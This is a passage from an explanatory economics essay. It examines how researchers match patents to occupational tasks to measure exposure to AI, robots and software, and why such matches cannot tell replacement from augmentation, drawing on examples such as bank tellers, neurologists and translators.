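A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. The 0.84 here is high, but it measures agreement between the two people, not the quality of the matches. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, they both called 46 relevant and 46 irrelevant, and disagreed about the other eight, four each way. Observed agreement would be 0.92, chance agreement would be 0.5, and kappa would be 0.84, even though only about half the matches were right. Septiandri and colleagues reported the agreement but not how many pairs the two people judged relevant, which readers need to know to assess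 the matches.

They also tested whether shorter pieces of text would work better. They took 100 abstracts that were already closely linked to a task, split them into 356 sentences, and compared each sentence with the task. For 99 of the abstracts, the whole abstract was more similar to the task than its best sentence was. This supports using whole abstracts to some extent, but higher similarity does not always mean a more accurate match, as the counsellors' example shows.

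Another check added 153,854 patents from China, Japan and South Korea, more than six times the number of US patents. The new scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the old ones, so the overall ranking does not depend much on using American patents. Some occupations still moved into the impacted group, including bakers, solar panel installers and dredge operators. Dredge operators had been second from the bottom. The high correlation also does not rule out matching errors, because any phrase that causes wrong matches in one set of patents will also cause them in the other. Versions of the score for robots and software were associated with past declines in employment and wages, but that does not show whether particular matches are correct either.

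### Counting all the patents that match

Meindl and colleagues had already tried a different approach, matching patents to individual tasks. They used 15.3 million patents from 1970 to 2020, one per patent family, to study the "fourth industrial revolution", a label for connected and data-driven technologies that include AI. They kept tasks separate because combining their descriptions can hide what people in a job do. A barber's combined task descriptions, for example, are full of words like "shampoo" and "hair", so the nearest patents are likely to be for hair-care products.

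Short descriptions have the opposite weakness, since a single word can dominate the match. One O*NET task involves estimating the cost of car designs, and a search might return patents for cheap car designs. Meindl and colleagues dealt with this by combining each task with others that involve the same activity, such as estimating production costs, while giving extra weight to the original. The match then depends more on the shared activity and less on the setting. This addresses the kind of mistake that AI Impact makes with treatment plans, although Meindl and colleagues used older word embeddings that ignore word order.

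The researchers accepted a match if its similarity was at least nine standard deviations above the mean. Even with this cut-off, the typical task matched about 32,000 patents, and some matched more than 500,000. They inspected examples with high similarity and found them good, but this is weaker evidence about the many matches near the cut-off. For each task, they took the logarithm of the number of matching patents, so going from 100 to 200 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. An occupation's score is the average of these values over its tasks, weighted by importance.

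Sytsma and Sousa compared the titles of about 8 million US patents with O*NET tasks, using a model that Google had adapted to patent language. They required a similarity of 0.80. When they tried 0.75 instead, the rank correlation between the two sets of match counts was 0.83, so the choice of cut-off made some difference to which tasks looked most exposed. They calculated each occupation's exposure in a given year as follows:

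Exposure(o, y) = Σ [100 × m(i, y) ÷ M(y)] × w(i, o)

In this formula, m(i, y) is the number of patents from year y that match task i, M(y) is the number of matches for all tasks that year, and w(i, o) is the importance of task i in occupation o, from one to five. With a fixed cut-off, the number of matches can grow as inventors patent more, but dividing by M(y) removes that growth. The formula also adds up tasks without dividing by their number, so an occupation with 40 tasks will score twice as high as one with 20 if their tasks are equally important and attract equally many patents.

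In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2023), Sytsma and Sousa acknowledge that their model links words that often appear together. A task that mentions slings and hooks will match patents about slings and hooks whether or not the match is good. RAND's summary of the study reports that all occupations had some exposure by 1989 and concludes that technology could already perform many human tasks. That conclusion does not follow, because one sufficiently similar patent title is enough to give an occupation some exposure.

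### Newer measures

*Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses language models at more stages, to cover technology of all kinds since the nineteenth century. One model summarises the main innovation in each patent, which reduces the effect of uneven text quality in digitised old patents. Because official task descriptions go back only to 1939, another model searches the web and lists what people in each census occupation did in each decade from 1850 to 2010. The generated lists resemble the official ones where both exist, especially for 2010, where the model had probably found O*NET itself. No comparable catalogue exists for checking the lists for the 1850s.

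A task's exposure is the share of all patents in a period whose similarity to the task is above the 95th percentile for that decade. Liu and colleagues got nearly identical results with the 90th and 99th percentiles. Because each decade has its own cut-off, they warn against reading much into long-run trends in the scores. Like Webb's shares, their measure shows the direction of invention, not its amount.

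They then calculate an occupation's mean exposure and how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. Suppose two occupations have five tasks each. In the first, each task matches 5 percent of patents. In the second, one task matches 25 percent and the others match none. Mean exposure is 5 percent in both, but concentration, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 in the first and 100 in the second. Liu and colleagues expect concentration to matter because a worker in the second occupation can shift time to the four unaffected tasks.

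| Measure | Patent text | What passes as a match | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Titles | Same verb and same group of nouns | Frequency of matching phrases among the technology's patents |
| Septiandri and colleagues | Titles and abstracts | Nearest patent, if the task is in the top tenth | Share of tasks with a near enough patent |
| Meindl and colleagues | Abstracts | Similarity nine standard deviations above the mean | Average logarithm of the number of matching patents |
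| Sytsma and Sousa | Titles | Similarity of at least 0.80 | Each task's share of all matches, added up |
| Liu and colleagues | Summaries by a language model | Similarity above the 95th percentile for the era | Average share of patents that match a task, and its concentration |

These measures agree most about manual work. Meindl and colleagues and Septiandri and colleagues both give floor sanders and meat cutters low scores. They agree much less about office work. Meindl and colleagues give some of their highest scores to credit authorisers and data entry keyers, while Septiandri and colleagues put brokerage clerks and insurance underwriters in their bottom 20. Webb's draft gave political scientists a high AI score, but Septiandri and colleagues, using patents from 2010 to 2022, rank them among the 20 least impacted occupations. Some of this disagreement comes from using different patents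 and years, but two reasonable methods could still give opposite answers about how exposed an office job is.

Some recent work has moved away from patents. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, argue that Webb's robot score reflects the factory machines of past decades. They had a language model rate how closely 16 robot capabilities, some of which developers are still working towards, relate to 52 human abilities. The resulting ranking puts pile-driver operators first, while the AI Impact ranking puts them last.

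## Why can a matched patent not show whether a worker is replaced or augmented?

Even if a language model matched patents to tasks without error, the matches would not show whether an invention replaces the people who do a task or makes them better at it. A patent describes what an invention does, but not who does the work once an employer has installed it. Demand for an occupation can rise or fall even when an invention automates a whole task. If demand rises, current workers can still lose out, because employers may prefer new recruits.

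Economists call this an identification problem. Data identify a quantity only if different values of the quantity would produce different data. A matching method computes a score from the text of a patent and the text of a task. Both texts are the same whether a hospital uses the invention to replace workers or to augment them, so the score is the same too, however good the language model. Some inventors write that their machine saves labour, and researchers have searched patents for such wording, but similarity to a task doesn't provide that kind of hint. To tell whether a match means replacement or augmentation, a researcher needs either an assumption or data on what happened where people used the invention.

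### What two patents leave open

Neurologists have the ninth-highest AI Impact score in the ranking by Septiandri and colleagues, with 11 of their 24 tasks above the cut-off. Their closest match, with a similarity of 0.835, is between the task of interpreting brain scans, including positron emission tomography (PET) scans, and a patent application called *PET Quantitative Localization System and Operation Method Thereof* (2022).

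The application covers software that works out which side of the brain is diseased. It lines up a patient's PET scan, which shows how much glucose each part of the brain takes up, with a sharper MRI scan. It then uses a standard atlas to divide the brain into regions and compares each region on the left with its counterpart on the right:

index = 2 × (left − right) ÷ (left + right)

If uptake is 4 on the left and 5 on the right, the index is −0.22. A machine-learning model uses the indexes for all the regions to determine, for example, whether the left or the right hippocampus is scarred, and the answer appears on a screen.

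As with software that finds spots on chest scans, a hospital could use this to replace a doctor's reading or to augment it. It could pass the answer straight to the surgeons, or it could have a neurologist read every scan and use the indexes as a check. The inventors gave some support to both uses. They wrote that the most accurate model could provide "auxiliary interpretation", which sounds like help for a doctor, but also that their measurements avoid "the inaccuracy of human eye interpretation", which sounds more like a reason to do without one. Both phrases appear in the long description but not in the title or abstract, the only parts that Septiandri and colleagues compared with tasks. The numbered claims mention processors, scans and patients but no doctors.

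Knowing that the software works would not show whether it replaces neurologists or assists them. *Machine Learning Quantitative Analysis of FDG PET Images of Medial Temporal Lobe* (2022), a clinical study of this kind of analysis, found that reading the scans by eye identified the correct side less often than "machine-assisted interpretation", and that the software was right for every patient in the test set. A hospital manager could respond by letting the software decide or by buying it for every neurologist. The inventors also checked their system on 93 patients who had already had surgery for scarring on one side, so the system only had to choose between left and right. A neurologist who interprets a scan may also have to notice that the patient has some other disease. The patent therefore covers only part of the matched task, although the score counts the whole task.

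The second example has a similarity of 0.885, the highest among the closest matches for the top 20 occupations. It pairs a task of electro-mechanical technicians, training robots with AI software or interactive techniques, with a patent titled "Backup control based continuous training of robots". The patent describes a robot that monitors its own work and sends a request to a remote operator when it calculates that its chance of completing a job has fallen below a threshold. The operator guides the robot through the difficulty, and the system then uses a record of the operator's actions to improve the robot's AI model.

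A factory where a technician trains each robot in separate sessions could drop the sessions and let the robots learn from operators in a call centre. The technician would lose the task, and someone in a different occupation would gain one. Or the factory could make the technician the remote operator, who could look after 20 robots and step in only when one got stuck. Each hour of the technician's time would then be much more productive.

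The second arrangement might not last. The robot can learn from each rescue, so its requests for help should become rarer, and a factory that needed five technicians in the first year might need one in the third. The effect on technicians would then have changed from augmentation to replacement without any change in the patent. The patent may also match a different job from the one the robot does. If the robot packs boxes, it is most likely to replace packers, but its patent best matches the technicians.

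Septiandri and colleagues treat their score as a measure of automation, yet they list neurologists and air traffic controllers, two of the ten highest-scoring occupations, as examples of workers whom AI augments rather than replaces. They may well be right about both jobs, but they could not have learned this from the score, which does not distinguish augmentation from replacement. Their separate augmentation score matches patents with detailed job titles instead of tasks.

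### From the task to the occupation

Even if we knew that a machine had completely taken over a task, the effect on employment in the occupation would depend on how much of the job the task made up, what happened to the remaining tasks, and how much more of the product customers bought. In its summary of Sytsma and Sousa's patent matches, RAND (2023) reports that the most exposed tasks are typically ones that people do less often. Losing such a task may change a worker's job very little.

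Webb used a model with two levels to analyse partial automation. At the lower level, tasks combine to make an occupation's output, and at the upper level, occupations' outputs combine to make the economy's output. A translator, to simplify greatly, drafts a text and then revises it. These tasks are complements, because a draft is of little use until someone revises it. If software takes over the drafting, drafts become easy to produce. This helps translators by making revision the scarce part of the job, but it also hurts them because each page needs less of their time.

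The upper level, substitution between occupations, determines which effect is larger. If cheaper translation leads companies to buy more of it in place of other things, such as the services of bilingual sales staff, translators can end up with more work than before. In Webb's model, when tasks are complements, demand for the partly automated occupation rises once the parameter for this substitution is above 0.5. That threshold depends on how the model describes production, so it would be wrong to look for 0.5 in data on a real occupation. The useful result is that easier substitution between tasks affects the worker very differently from easier substitution between occupations, and a patent match doesn't measure how easy either one is.

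A made-up example shows how much demand must grow to preserve translators' jobs when software speeds up their work. A translator takes two hours to translate a page. The customer pays $100 for it, of which $60 is the translator's pay. Customers order 1,000 pages, which take 2,000 hours. Software that costs almost nothing then cuts the time to one hour per page. If hourly pay stays the same and agencies pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 30 percent to $70. Customers would then have to order 2,000 pages, twice as many as before, to keep the same number of translators busy.

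Whether they will depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity that people buy responds to the price. With a constant elasticity ε, the number of pages is multiplied by 0.7 to the power −ε. Hours per page are multiplied by 0.5, so total hours grow only if:

0.5 × 0.7^(−ε) > 1

This gives ε > ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.7, which is about 1.94.

| Elasticity of demand | Pages ordered at $70 | Translators' hours | Change in hours |
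|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,195 | 1,195 | −40% |
| 1.0 | 1,429 | 1,429 | −29% |
| 1.5 | 1,707 | 1,707 | −15% |
| 2.0 | 2,041 | 2,041 | +2% |
| 3.0 | 2,915 | 2,915 | +46% |

With an elasticity of 1, customers spend as much on translation as they did before, but translators lose 29 percent of their hours because their pay now makes up 43 percent of the price instead of 60 percent. The elasticity above which their hours rise also depends on how far the price falls. If the price halved along with the labour, hours would rise at any elasticity above 1. If agencies kept most of the saving as profit and cut the price by only 10 percent, the elasticity would have to be above 6.6. To predict what drafting software will do to translators, an economist therefore needs information about competition between agencies and about their customers, which the patent does not contain.

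The calculation takes it as given that the software halves the labour. In the model of Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, employers choose how much capital, such as machines or software, to use in each task. An innovation makes that capital cheaper for its quality. The effect on the pay of the people who do the task is proportional to:

(ψ − ν) ÷ (ν + ζ)

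Here ψ is the elasticity of demand for the task, ν is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in that task, and ζ measures how readily workers supply more labour when pay rises. The denominator is positive, so the sign depends on whether ψ or ν is larger. Workers lose if ν is larger, because employers switch from people to machines faster than their need for the task grows, and gain if ψ is larger, because the extra demand for the task outweighs the switch. Kogan and colleagues trace this condition to the economist John Hicks, who published it in 1932.

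If wages don't change, demand for labour in the task changes by approximately (ψ − ν) times capital's share of the task's cost times the fall in the price of capital. Suppose capital makes up 40 percent of the cost, its price falls by 10 percent and ψ is 1. If ν is 3, demand for labour falls by about 8 percent. If ν is 0.5, it rises by about 2 percent. The invention, the patent and the task can be identical in both cases, so matching the patent to the task can't show which one applies.

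For the neurologists, ν would depend partly on rules. If law or insurers require a doctor to sign every scan report, software can't easily replace the doctor, and ν is low. The same software could have a much higher ν in a country without such a rule. Kogan and colleagues note that most estimates of ψ are close to 1, which helps a little, but they could not obtain ν directly from a patent. They therefore assumed that technology replaces labour in routine tasks and augments it in others, and acknowledged that whether this is appropriate is "ultimately an empirical question".

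### The bank tellers

The ATM is the best-known example of automation that did not shrink an occupation. It hands out cash, which is one of a bank teller's main tasks, so a patent on it would be an obvious match. But Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) reports the economist James Bessen's finding that the number of American tellers held steady, and even rose slightly, as ATMs spread. He attributed this to banks opening more branches, because a branch with ATMs needed fewer tellers and cost less to run. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributes the past growth in teller jobs to the expansion of branches. ATMs were not the only reason for that expansion, since American lawmakers were also removing restrictions on where banks could operate.

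The later data are much worse for tellers. The number of bank branches rose to more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by about 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025) puts the decline at 19 percent between 2014 and 2024. More than 340,000 teller jobs remain, nearly 30 percent fewer than in 2010, and job postings have dropped by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects teller jobs to fall another 13 percent between 2025 and 2035.

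The Bureau of Labor Statistics named online and mobile banking as one of the causes of the fall in teller jobs it projected between 2016 and 2026. ATMs made branches cheaper to run, but banking apps let many customers do without a branch. The app may also match the teller's tasks less closely than the ATM did, just as Webb's ticket barrier is a poor match for a ticket inspector's work.

In *The Decline of Bank Branching*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025) studied bank branch openings and closings from 2001 to 2023. They found that both were more common where customers used digital banking more and moved their money in response to interest rates. Banks kept branches where depositors paid less attention to rates, because they could pay those depositors less interest. A teller's job security therefore depended partly on how closely the bank's customers followed interest rates, which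 a patent for a cash machine would not describe.

This is all consistent with Bessen's account of the earlier period, when new branches offset the need for fewer tellers in each one. Once banks stopped adding branches, that offset disappeared. A researcher who judged the effect of ATMs on tellers from employment data up to 2005 could therefore reach a different answer from one who used data up to 2025. The productivity effect is real, but it can end when customers have as much of a service as they want or find another way to get it.

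### From the occupation to the person

The number of teller jobs is declining, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 26,800 openings a year, all of them to replace people who move to other occupations or leave the labour force, so someone can still find work as a teller in a decade when the occupation shrinks. Workers can also end up worse off in an occupation that is growing.

Kogan and colleagues found evidence of this second pattern. They used US Social Security Administration earnings records for 1978 to 2016, linked to survey data on each worker's occupation and education. They could therefore see what work someone did before a related technology arrived and follow that person's earnings afterwards, even if the person changed employer or occupation. Where workers were more exposed to technologies that the researchers classed as labour-augmenting, total pay in the occupation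 and industry rose, mainly because employers hired more people. New entrants earned more, but existing workers earned somewhat less, with the losses concentrated among those who were older or better paid than their peers.

Average pay in an occupation can hide losses to the workers already in it. Suppose ten workers earn $60,000 each. After a new tool is introduced, their pay falls to $57,000, and employers hire five people who already know the tool at $66,000. Employment has grown by half and average pay is still $60,000, but the original ten workers each earn $3,000 less.

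Kogan and colleagues' explanation is that some skills are specific to a particular generation of technology. A neurologist known for reading difficult PET scans by eye earns extra for that skill. If good software makes epilepsy surgery possible for more patients, hospitals may need more neurologists, but they will have less reason to pay extra for that skill. The finding depends on how Kogan and colleagues sorted technologies. If some of the inventions they called augmenting really replaced labour, that could account for part of the fall in earnings, but the rise in employment would be harder to explain.

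Kogan and colleagues' results for labour-saving technology show the opposite problem. Average pay in the exposed groups fell only modestly, but individual workers lost considerably more. If the lowest-paid workers leave first, average pay among those who remain rises, so a study of an occupation's average pay will understate workers' losses. More than half of the average worker's loss came from a higher chance of what they call job destruction, in which a worker changes employer and takes a large cut in earnings.

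Labour shortages may protect current workers, since a machine that fills a vacancy does not displace anyone. Septiandri and colleagues found that sectors with higher AI Impact scores also had higher vacancy rates in 2022, with a correlation of 0.58, and argued that shortages would limit AI's effect on labour. This support is weak because they excluded accommodation and food services from the correlation as an outlier, and because vacancies in 2022 do not reliably predict whether a sector will be short of workers when a patented invention comes into use.

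### Is the distinction useful at all?

Economists disagree about whether "replace" and "augment" are good categories for technology. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose models much of this research builds on, separate automation from the creation of new tasks. In automation, machines take over tasks that people used to do, and labour's share of income falls even if output grows. New tasks in which people have an advantage push that share back up. Both processes change which tasks people do, but a patent can only be matched to tasks already listed in O*NET, so the match will miss any new kind of work that the invention creates.

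In a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the distinction matters because machines built to imitate people make workers easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining power. Machines that extend what people can do, he argued, keep workers indispensable and able to claim a share of the gains. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Brynjolfsson thought researchers, companies and governments all had too strong an incentive to pursue imitation, and urged them to put more effort into augmentation.

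Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied that automating one worker's task can augment another worker. In their example, London cab drivers spend years memorising the city's streets, and satellite navigation automates that skill. The same device augments people who can drive but don't know London, because it lets them do a job they couldn't do before. It does both, so an inventor who wanted to build only augmenting technology would not know whether to build it.

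It is a strong argument against labeling each invention as replacing or augmenting workers, and it applies directly to patents. The PET software could let a hospital without a specialist find the side of the lesion, which would augment its general doctors and make the skills of specialists elsewhere less scarce. But the argument does not refute Brynjolfsson's broader concern, because two inventions can each help some workers and hurt others yet differ greatly in how much they benefit workers overall.

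David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) proposed asking instead whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. If it removes the inexpert part, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so wages rise while employment tends to fall. If it removes the expert part, more people qualify, so employment can grow while wages fall. Their historical evidence fits this pattern. A single technology can therefore raise an occupation's pay and reduce its employment, or the reverse, and neither "replaced" nor "augmented" describes that very well. One patent can also have different effects in two occupations that share a task, if the task is the hardest part of one job and the easiest part of the other.

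Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, turn a related idea into a third category, simplification. In their model, what a worker produces in a task that a machine can't take over is:

output = time × γ × f(h, r)

γ is human productivity in the task, h is the worker's skills, r is the skills the task requires, and f measures how well the two fit. Augmentation raises γ, which helps everyone who does the task. Simplification lowers r, which helps less skilled workers most. Automation moves the task to a separate group that machines do. To apply the model to AI, Althoff and Reichardt had language models assess how far AI could do each of these things to each task, so they did not have to infer it from patents.

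In Althoff and Reichardt's scenario of moderate AI progress, the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24 percent, mostly because of simplification. Automation and augmentation produce most of the 28 percent rise in average wages but have little effect on relative wages. If the model is right, researchers who separate automation from augmentation could still miss the change that matters most for inequality. The figures are sensitive to the assumptions, however. When Althoff and Reichardt included the cost of adopting AI, which is higher for less skilled workers, average wages rose by only 0.3 percent, though the wage ratio still fell by 15 percent.

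Another approach is to assume that AI replaces labour in the tasks it matches and to examine how those tasks are spread over a job. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, using data on the AI that companies adopted between 2010 and 2023. They used online résumés to find the employees who built AI applications at each company, had language models extract what the applications did, and compared these uses with O*NET tasks. This is still text matching, but the texts describe AI at a particular employer rather than a patented invention that may never be used.

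Hampole and colleagues also found that when a task's exposure at a company was one standard deviation higher, the company later asked for the related skills about 2 percent less in its job postings, relative to other tasks. They took this as a reason to treat the applications as substitutes for labour in those tasks, a step the texts alone could not have justified.

The effect on an occupation's overall employment depended on how concentrated the exposure was, as Liu and colleagues had also expected. They give a customer service chatbot as an example of broad exposure and software that files expense reports as an example of concentrated exposure. Hampole and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure reduced the occupation's share of a company's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, while the same rise in concentration increased it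 by about 7.5 percent.

A growing company might both buy AI and hire more people without the AI causing the hiring. To deal with this, Hampole and colleagues looked at which universities each company had traditionally hired from. If those universities started producing more AI graduates, the company could adopt AI more cheaply for a reason that had little to do with its own prospects. The estimates above are based on these differences in the supply of graduates. Simpler estimates pointed in the same direction but were smaller. The data largely predate generative AI, so the sizes of the effects may be different now even if the same forces are at work.

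Companies that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the employment losses in exposed occupations. Within a company, highly exposed occupations lost about 3.1 percent of their employment relative to the least exposed ones. When Hampole and colleagues included company growth, they found that the best-paid and most exposed jobs slightly increased their share of total employment compared with low-paid, less exposed ones. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 percent of their share over five years. Food preparation and serving also lost share, even though AI could do few of its tasks, because restaurants and similar employers were less likely to adopt AI and grew more slowly than companies that did.

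## Did jobs with high patent exposure shrink?

In the decades up to 2010, employment and pay in jobs highly exposed to robots and software generally fell relative to similar jobs. For AI, the evidence so far is mixed. These findings come from regressions of later changes in employment and wages on a single exposure score, which counts replacing and augmenting inventions alike. The direction of the effect therefore comes from labour market data, not the patents. This is a sensible way to estimate the net effect of an old technology, but predicting the effect of a new one requires a further assumption.

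### Robots and software from 1980 to 2010

Webb divided the American workforce into cells, each made up of one occupation in one industry, such as welders in car manufacturing. He then related each cell's change in employment and wages between 1980 and 2010 to the occupation's exposure score. Septiandri and colleagues, who later repeated the exercise, write the regression as follows:

Δy = α + βx + γZ + ε

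Here Δy is the change in employment or wages in a cell, α is a constant for each industry, x is the occupation's exposure, Z stands for its other characteristics, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Exposure is a percentile, so a score of 90 means that 10 percent of workers are in more exposed occupations. The slope β is the difference in Δy associated with one more percentile point of exposure. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile is therefore associated with a difference of 50β.

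With the industry constant α, the regression compares welders in car factories with other workers in car factories. Without it, a decline in American manufacturing for other reasons, such as imports, could look like an effect of robots. But the constant also absorbs some of the productivity effect. If robots made cars cheaper and car makers hired more workers of every kind as a result, that gain would go into α. A negative β therefore means that exposed occupations did worse than others in the same industry, though both may have grown.

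Webb found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of robot exposure was associated with a 9 to 18 percent lower share of employment and 8 to 14 percent lower wages. For software exposure, the share of employment was 7 to 11 percent lower and wages were 2 to 6 percent lower. The ranges come from regressions with different controls, including education and how easily an employer could move the work abroad.

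Controlling for education affected Webb's robot estimates the most, cutting them by 40 to 50 percent, which seems to explain most of the width of the ranges. People with little education hold many of the jobs most exposed to robots, and Americans became much more educated over these 30 years. Fewer people were available for those jobs, so some of the jobs would have disappeared even without robots. But if robots were one reason employers wanted fewer workers without much education, controlling for education removes part of the effect Webb was trying to measure, so neither end of the range is clearly right.

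### Repeating the test with another score

Septiandri and colleagues built versions of their AI Impact score for robots and software and ran similar regressions. For employment, they measured change relative to the midpoint:

change = 2 × (later share − earlier share) ÷ (later share + earlier share)

A cell whose share of employment fell from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would have a change of −22 percent. This measure still works for cells that disappear, which get −200 percent.

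They reported that robots reduced employment by 9 percent and wages by 4 percent, and that software reduced employment by 10 percent and wages by 7 percent. These figures are close to Webb's, but their full results are more mixed. The table shows the change associated with moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure, calculated from their slopes.

| Technology and outcome | Exposure score alone | With all controls | Reported in the main text |
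|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, employment share | +18% | −9% | −9% |
| Robots, wages | −4% | −2% | −4% |
| Software, employment share | −6% | −10% | −10% |
| Software, wages | −7% | −4% | −7% |

The main text reports employment declines from regressions with all controls, but wage declines from regressions with few or no controls. In each case, it reports the larger decline. With all controls included for both outcomes, the declines would be 9 percent in employment and 2 percent in wages for robots, and 10 percent and 4 percent for software.

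The robot employment result also changes sign when controls are added. Without controls, higher robot exposure went with a growing share of employment, and comparing cells within industries did not change this. The estimate became negative only after Septiandri and colleagues controlled for education, and statistically distinguishable from zero only after they added starting wages. In Webb's results, controlling for education had weakened a relationship that was already negative. The robot-exposed jobs in Septiandri and colleagues' study shrank compared with jobs whose workers had similar education and pay, but not compared with manufacturing jobs in general.

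Septiandri and colleagues argue that false matches made Webb's estimates too large. His robot estimates are mostly larger than theirs, but false matches that fall more or less at random would normally weaken an estimated relationship, because they blur the difference between exposed and unexposed occupations. The software results don't fit the argument either, since their 7 percent fall in wages is larger than anything in Webb's range.

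Both studies describe averages over thousands of cells, and exposure explains very little of the variation between cells. In the replication, adding the robot score to the other controls raised the share of wage variation explained from 12.5 to 12.6 percent, and the increase was just as small for software. A person choosing a career in 1980 would have learned very little from either score about how a particular occupation would do by 2010.

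### From robots and software to AI

AI was too new in 2019 for Webb to measure 30 years of its effects. He instead assumed that exposure to AI would have the same kind of negative relationship with wages that exposure to robots and software had. Because well-paid jobs are more exposed to AI than badly paid ones, this assumption implies that AI will narrow the wage gap between them.

Webb projected that AI would reduce the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th (the 90:10 ratio) by 4 or 9 percent, depending on the slope he assumed. If the two wages were $60 and $12 an hour, the ratio would fall from 5 to 4.8 or 4.55.

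The direction of this projection depends entirely on the sign of the slope. In a simplified version, the change in the ratio is approximately:

change in 90:10 ratio = β × (exposure at the 90th percentile − exposure at the 10th)

Suppose 50 more points of exposure lower wages by 6 percent, and people at the top of this comparison have 35 more points of exposure than people at the bottom. The ratio then falls by about 4 percent. If 50 more points raised wages by 6 percent instead, the ratio would rise by about 4 percent.

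Webb knew that AI might also augment workers. His defence was that augmentation need not be correlated with replacement across occupations. If the jobs that AI replaces are no more likely than others to be jobs that it augments, augmentation adds noise to the regression but does not bias the slope. Some arithmetic shows how far this works. Suppose each unit of replacement exposure lowers employment by 10 percent and each unit of augmentation raises it by 4 percent. If a score captures only replacement, the regression will find:

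slope = −10 + 4k

Here k is the average extra augmentation that comes with one more unit of replacement exposure. If augmentation and replacement exposure are uncorrelated, k is 0 and the slope is −10, as Webb's defence requires. If k is 0.5, the slope is −8.

Lábaj, Oleš and Procházka (2024), in *Impact of Robots and Artificial Intelligence on Labor and Skill Demand*, report that Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024) measured exposure to automation and to augmentation separately and found that occupations more exposed to one tended to be more exposed to the other. Lábaj and colleagues reasonably conclude that estimates of displacement may be too small, because the same advances also help workers in those occupations. This makes Webb's negative slopes for robots and software more striking, since replacement outweighed whatever help the workers got.

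The evidence from past regressions is much less reassuring about AI, because they give the sum of the effects of replacement and augmentation for past technologies, and there is no particular reason for AI to have the same sum. If a unit of augmentation by AI raised employment by 30 percent instead of 4, the slope in the example would be −10 + 15, or +5, even though replacement would reduce employment as much as before.

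The defence also works only if the score measures replacement alone, but a patent match can indicate either replacement or augmentation. A score that adds up both kinds of exposure mixes their effects, even if the two are uncorrelated. If they also vary equally, the slope will be −3, the average of −10 and +4. A negative slope still shows that more exposed jobs fared worse overall, but it no longer measures how many workers the technology replaced.

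### AI exposure and hiring in the United States

Acemoglu and colleagues tested AI's effect on hiring directly, using nearly all online job vacancies in the United States from 2010 to 2018. They treated all of a company's vacancies in one local labour market as an establishment, and calculated its exposure from the occupations it advertised in 2010–2012. They then measured how its vacancies had changed by 2016–2018. They left out information technology and professional services because companies in these industries often sell AI instead of just using it.

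They ran each regression with Webb's score and with two scores based on people's ratings. One, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, links areas of AI progress to the abilities each occupation requires. The other, by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, measures how suitable tasks are for machine learning. The table shows the approximate percentage change in vacancies for jobs not involving AI skills when exposure was one standard deviation higher.

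| Score | No controls | Company size, area and industry | Area, within the same company | Also controlling for sales and office jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | −13.8 | −11.9 | −4.8 | −4.0 |
| Webb | −17.2 | −6.7 | −2.2 | +1.5 |
| Suitability for machine learning | +7.0 | +2.1 | +1.0 | −3.0 |

The first score gives a negative result every time. Webb's score initially shows the largest decline, but most of that decline disappears when branches of the same company are compared, and the final estimate is slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results for the third score are sometimes positive and sometimes negative. A researcher who had only one of these scores could have concluded that AI reduced hiring, had little effect on it, or even increased it.

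Two findings support giving the negative results more weight. First, establishments with high scores on the first measure also advertised more jobs requiring AI skills, which suggests they were adopting AI. The same was true of Webb's score in most regressions, though not after controlling for sales and office jobs. Suitability for machine learning predicted AI hiring less reliably, so it may be a poor guide to which employers adopted AI in this period. Second, the decline in non-AI hiring was concentrated between 2014 and 2018, when AI vacancies were growing fastest.

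Exposed establishments also stopped requesting some skills and began requesting others, which fits the idea that AI was changing the work. But the new skills were no more common in a company's exposed branches than in its other branches, so companies may have been adding them everywhere.

The model that Acemoglu and colleagues use shows what the sign of the hiring result can reveal. If AI fully replaces people in the exposed tasks, employment outside AI jobs changes by:

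[−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × exposure

The −1 is the displacement effect. In the rest of the bracket, ε is how strongly customers respond to price, ρ is how much of a cost reduction the establishment passes on to them, and π is the proportion by which AI reduces the cost of the tasks it takes over. If exposure is 0.2, ε is 3 and ρ is 1, a cost saving of 30 percent on those tasks reduces employment by 8 percent. A saving of 60 percent increases employment by 4 percent, even though AI replaces people in the same tasks in both cases.

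More hiring would have been hard to interpret, because either augmentation or replacement with large cost savings could have caused it. Less hiring is more informative because it is evidence against both explanations. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the AI of that period mainly replaced people in tasks and produced only modest productivity gains. This is a reasonable interpretation of the results with the first score, but it assumes that the exposure scores are unrelated to other reasons for hiring less.

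It is also unclear which jobs the establishments stopped advertising. The main regressions include all non-AI vacancies, even those in occupations with little exposure. Acemoglu and colleagues found that vacancies for exposed occupations fell, but they were wary of this result and left the estimates out. An establishment that happened to recruit many exposed workers in 2010 would probably have recruited fewer later even without AI.

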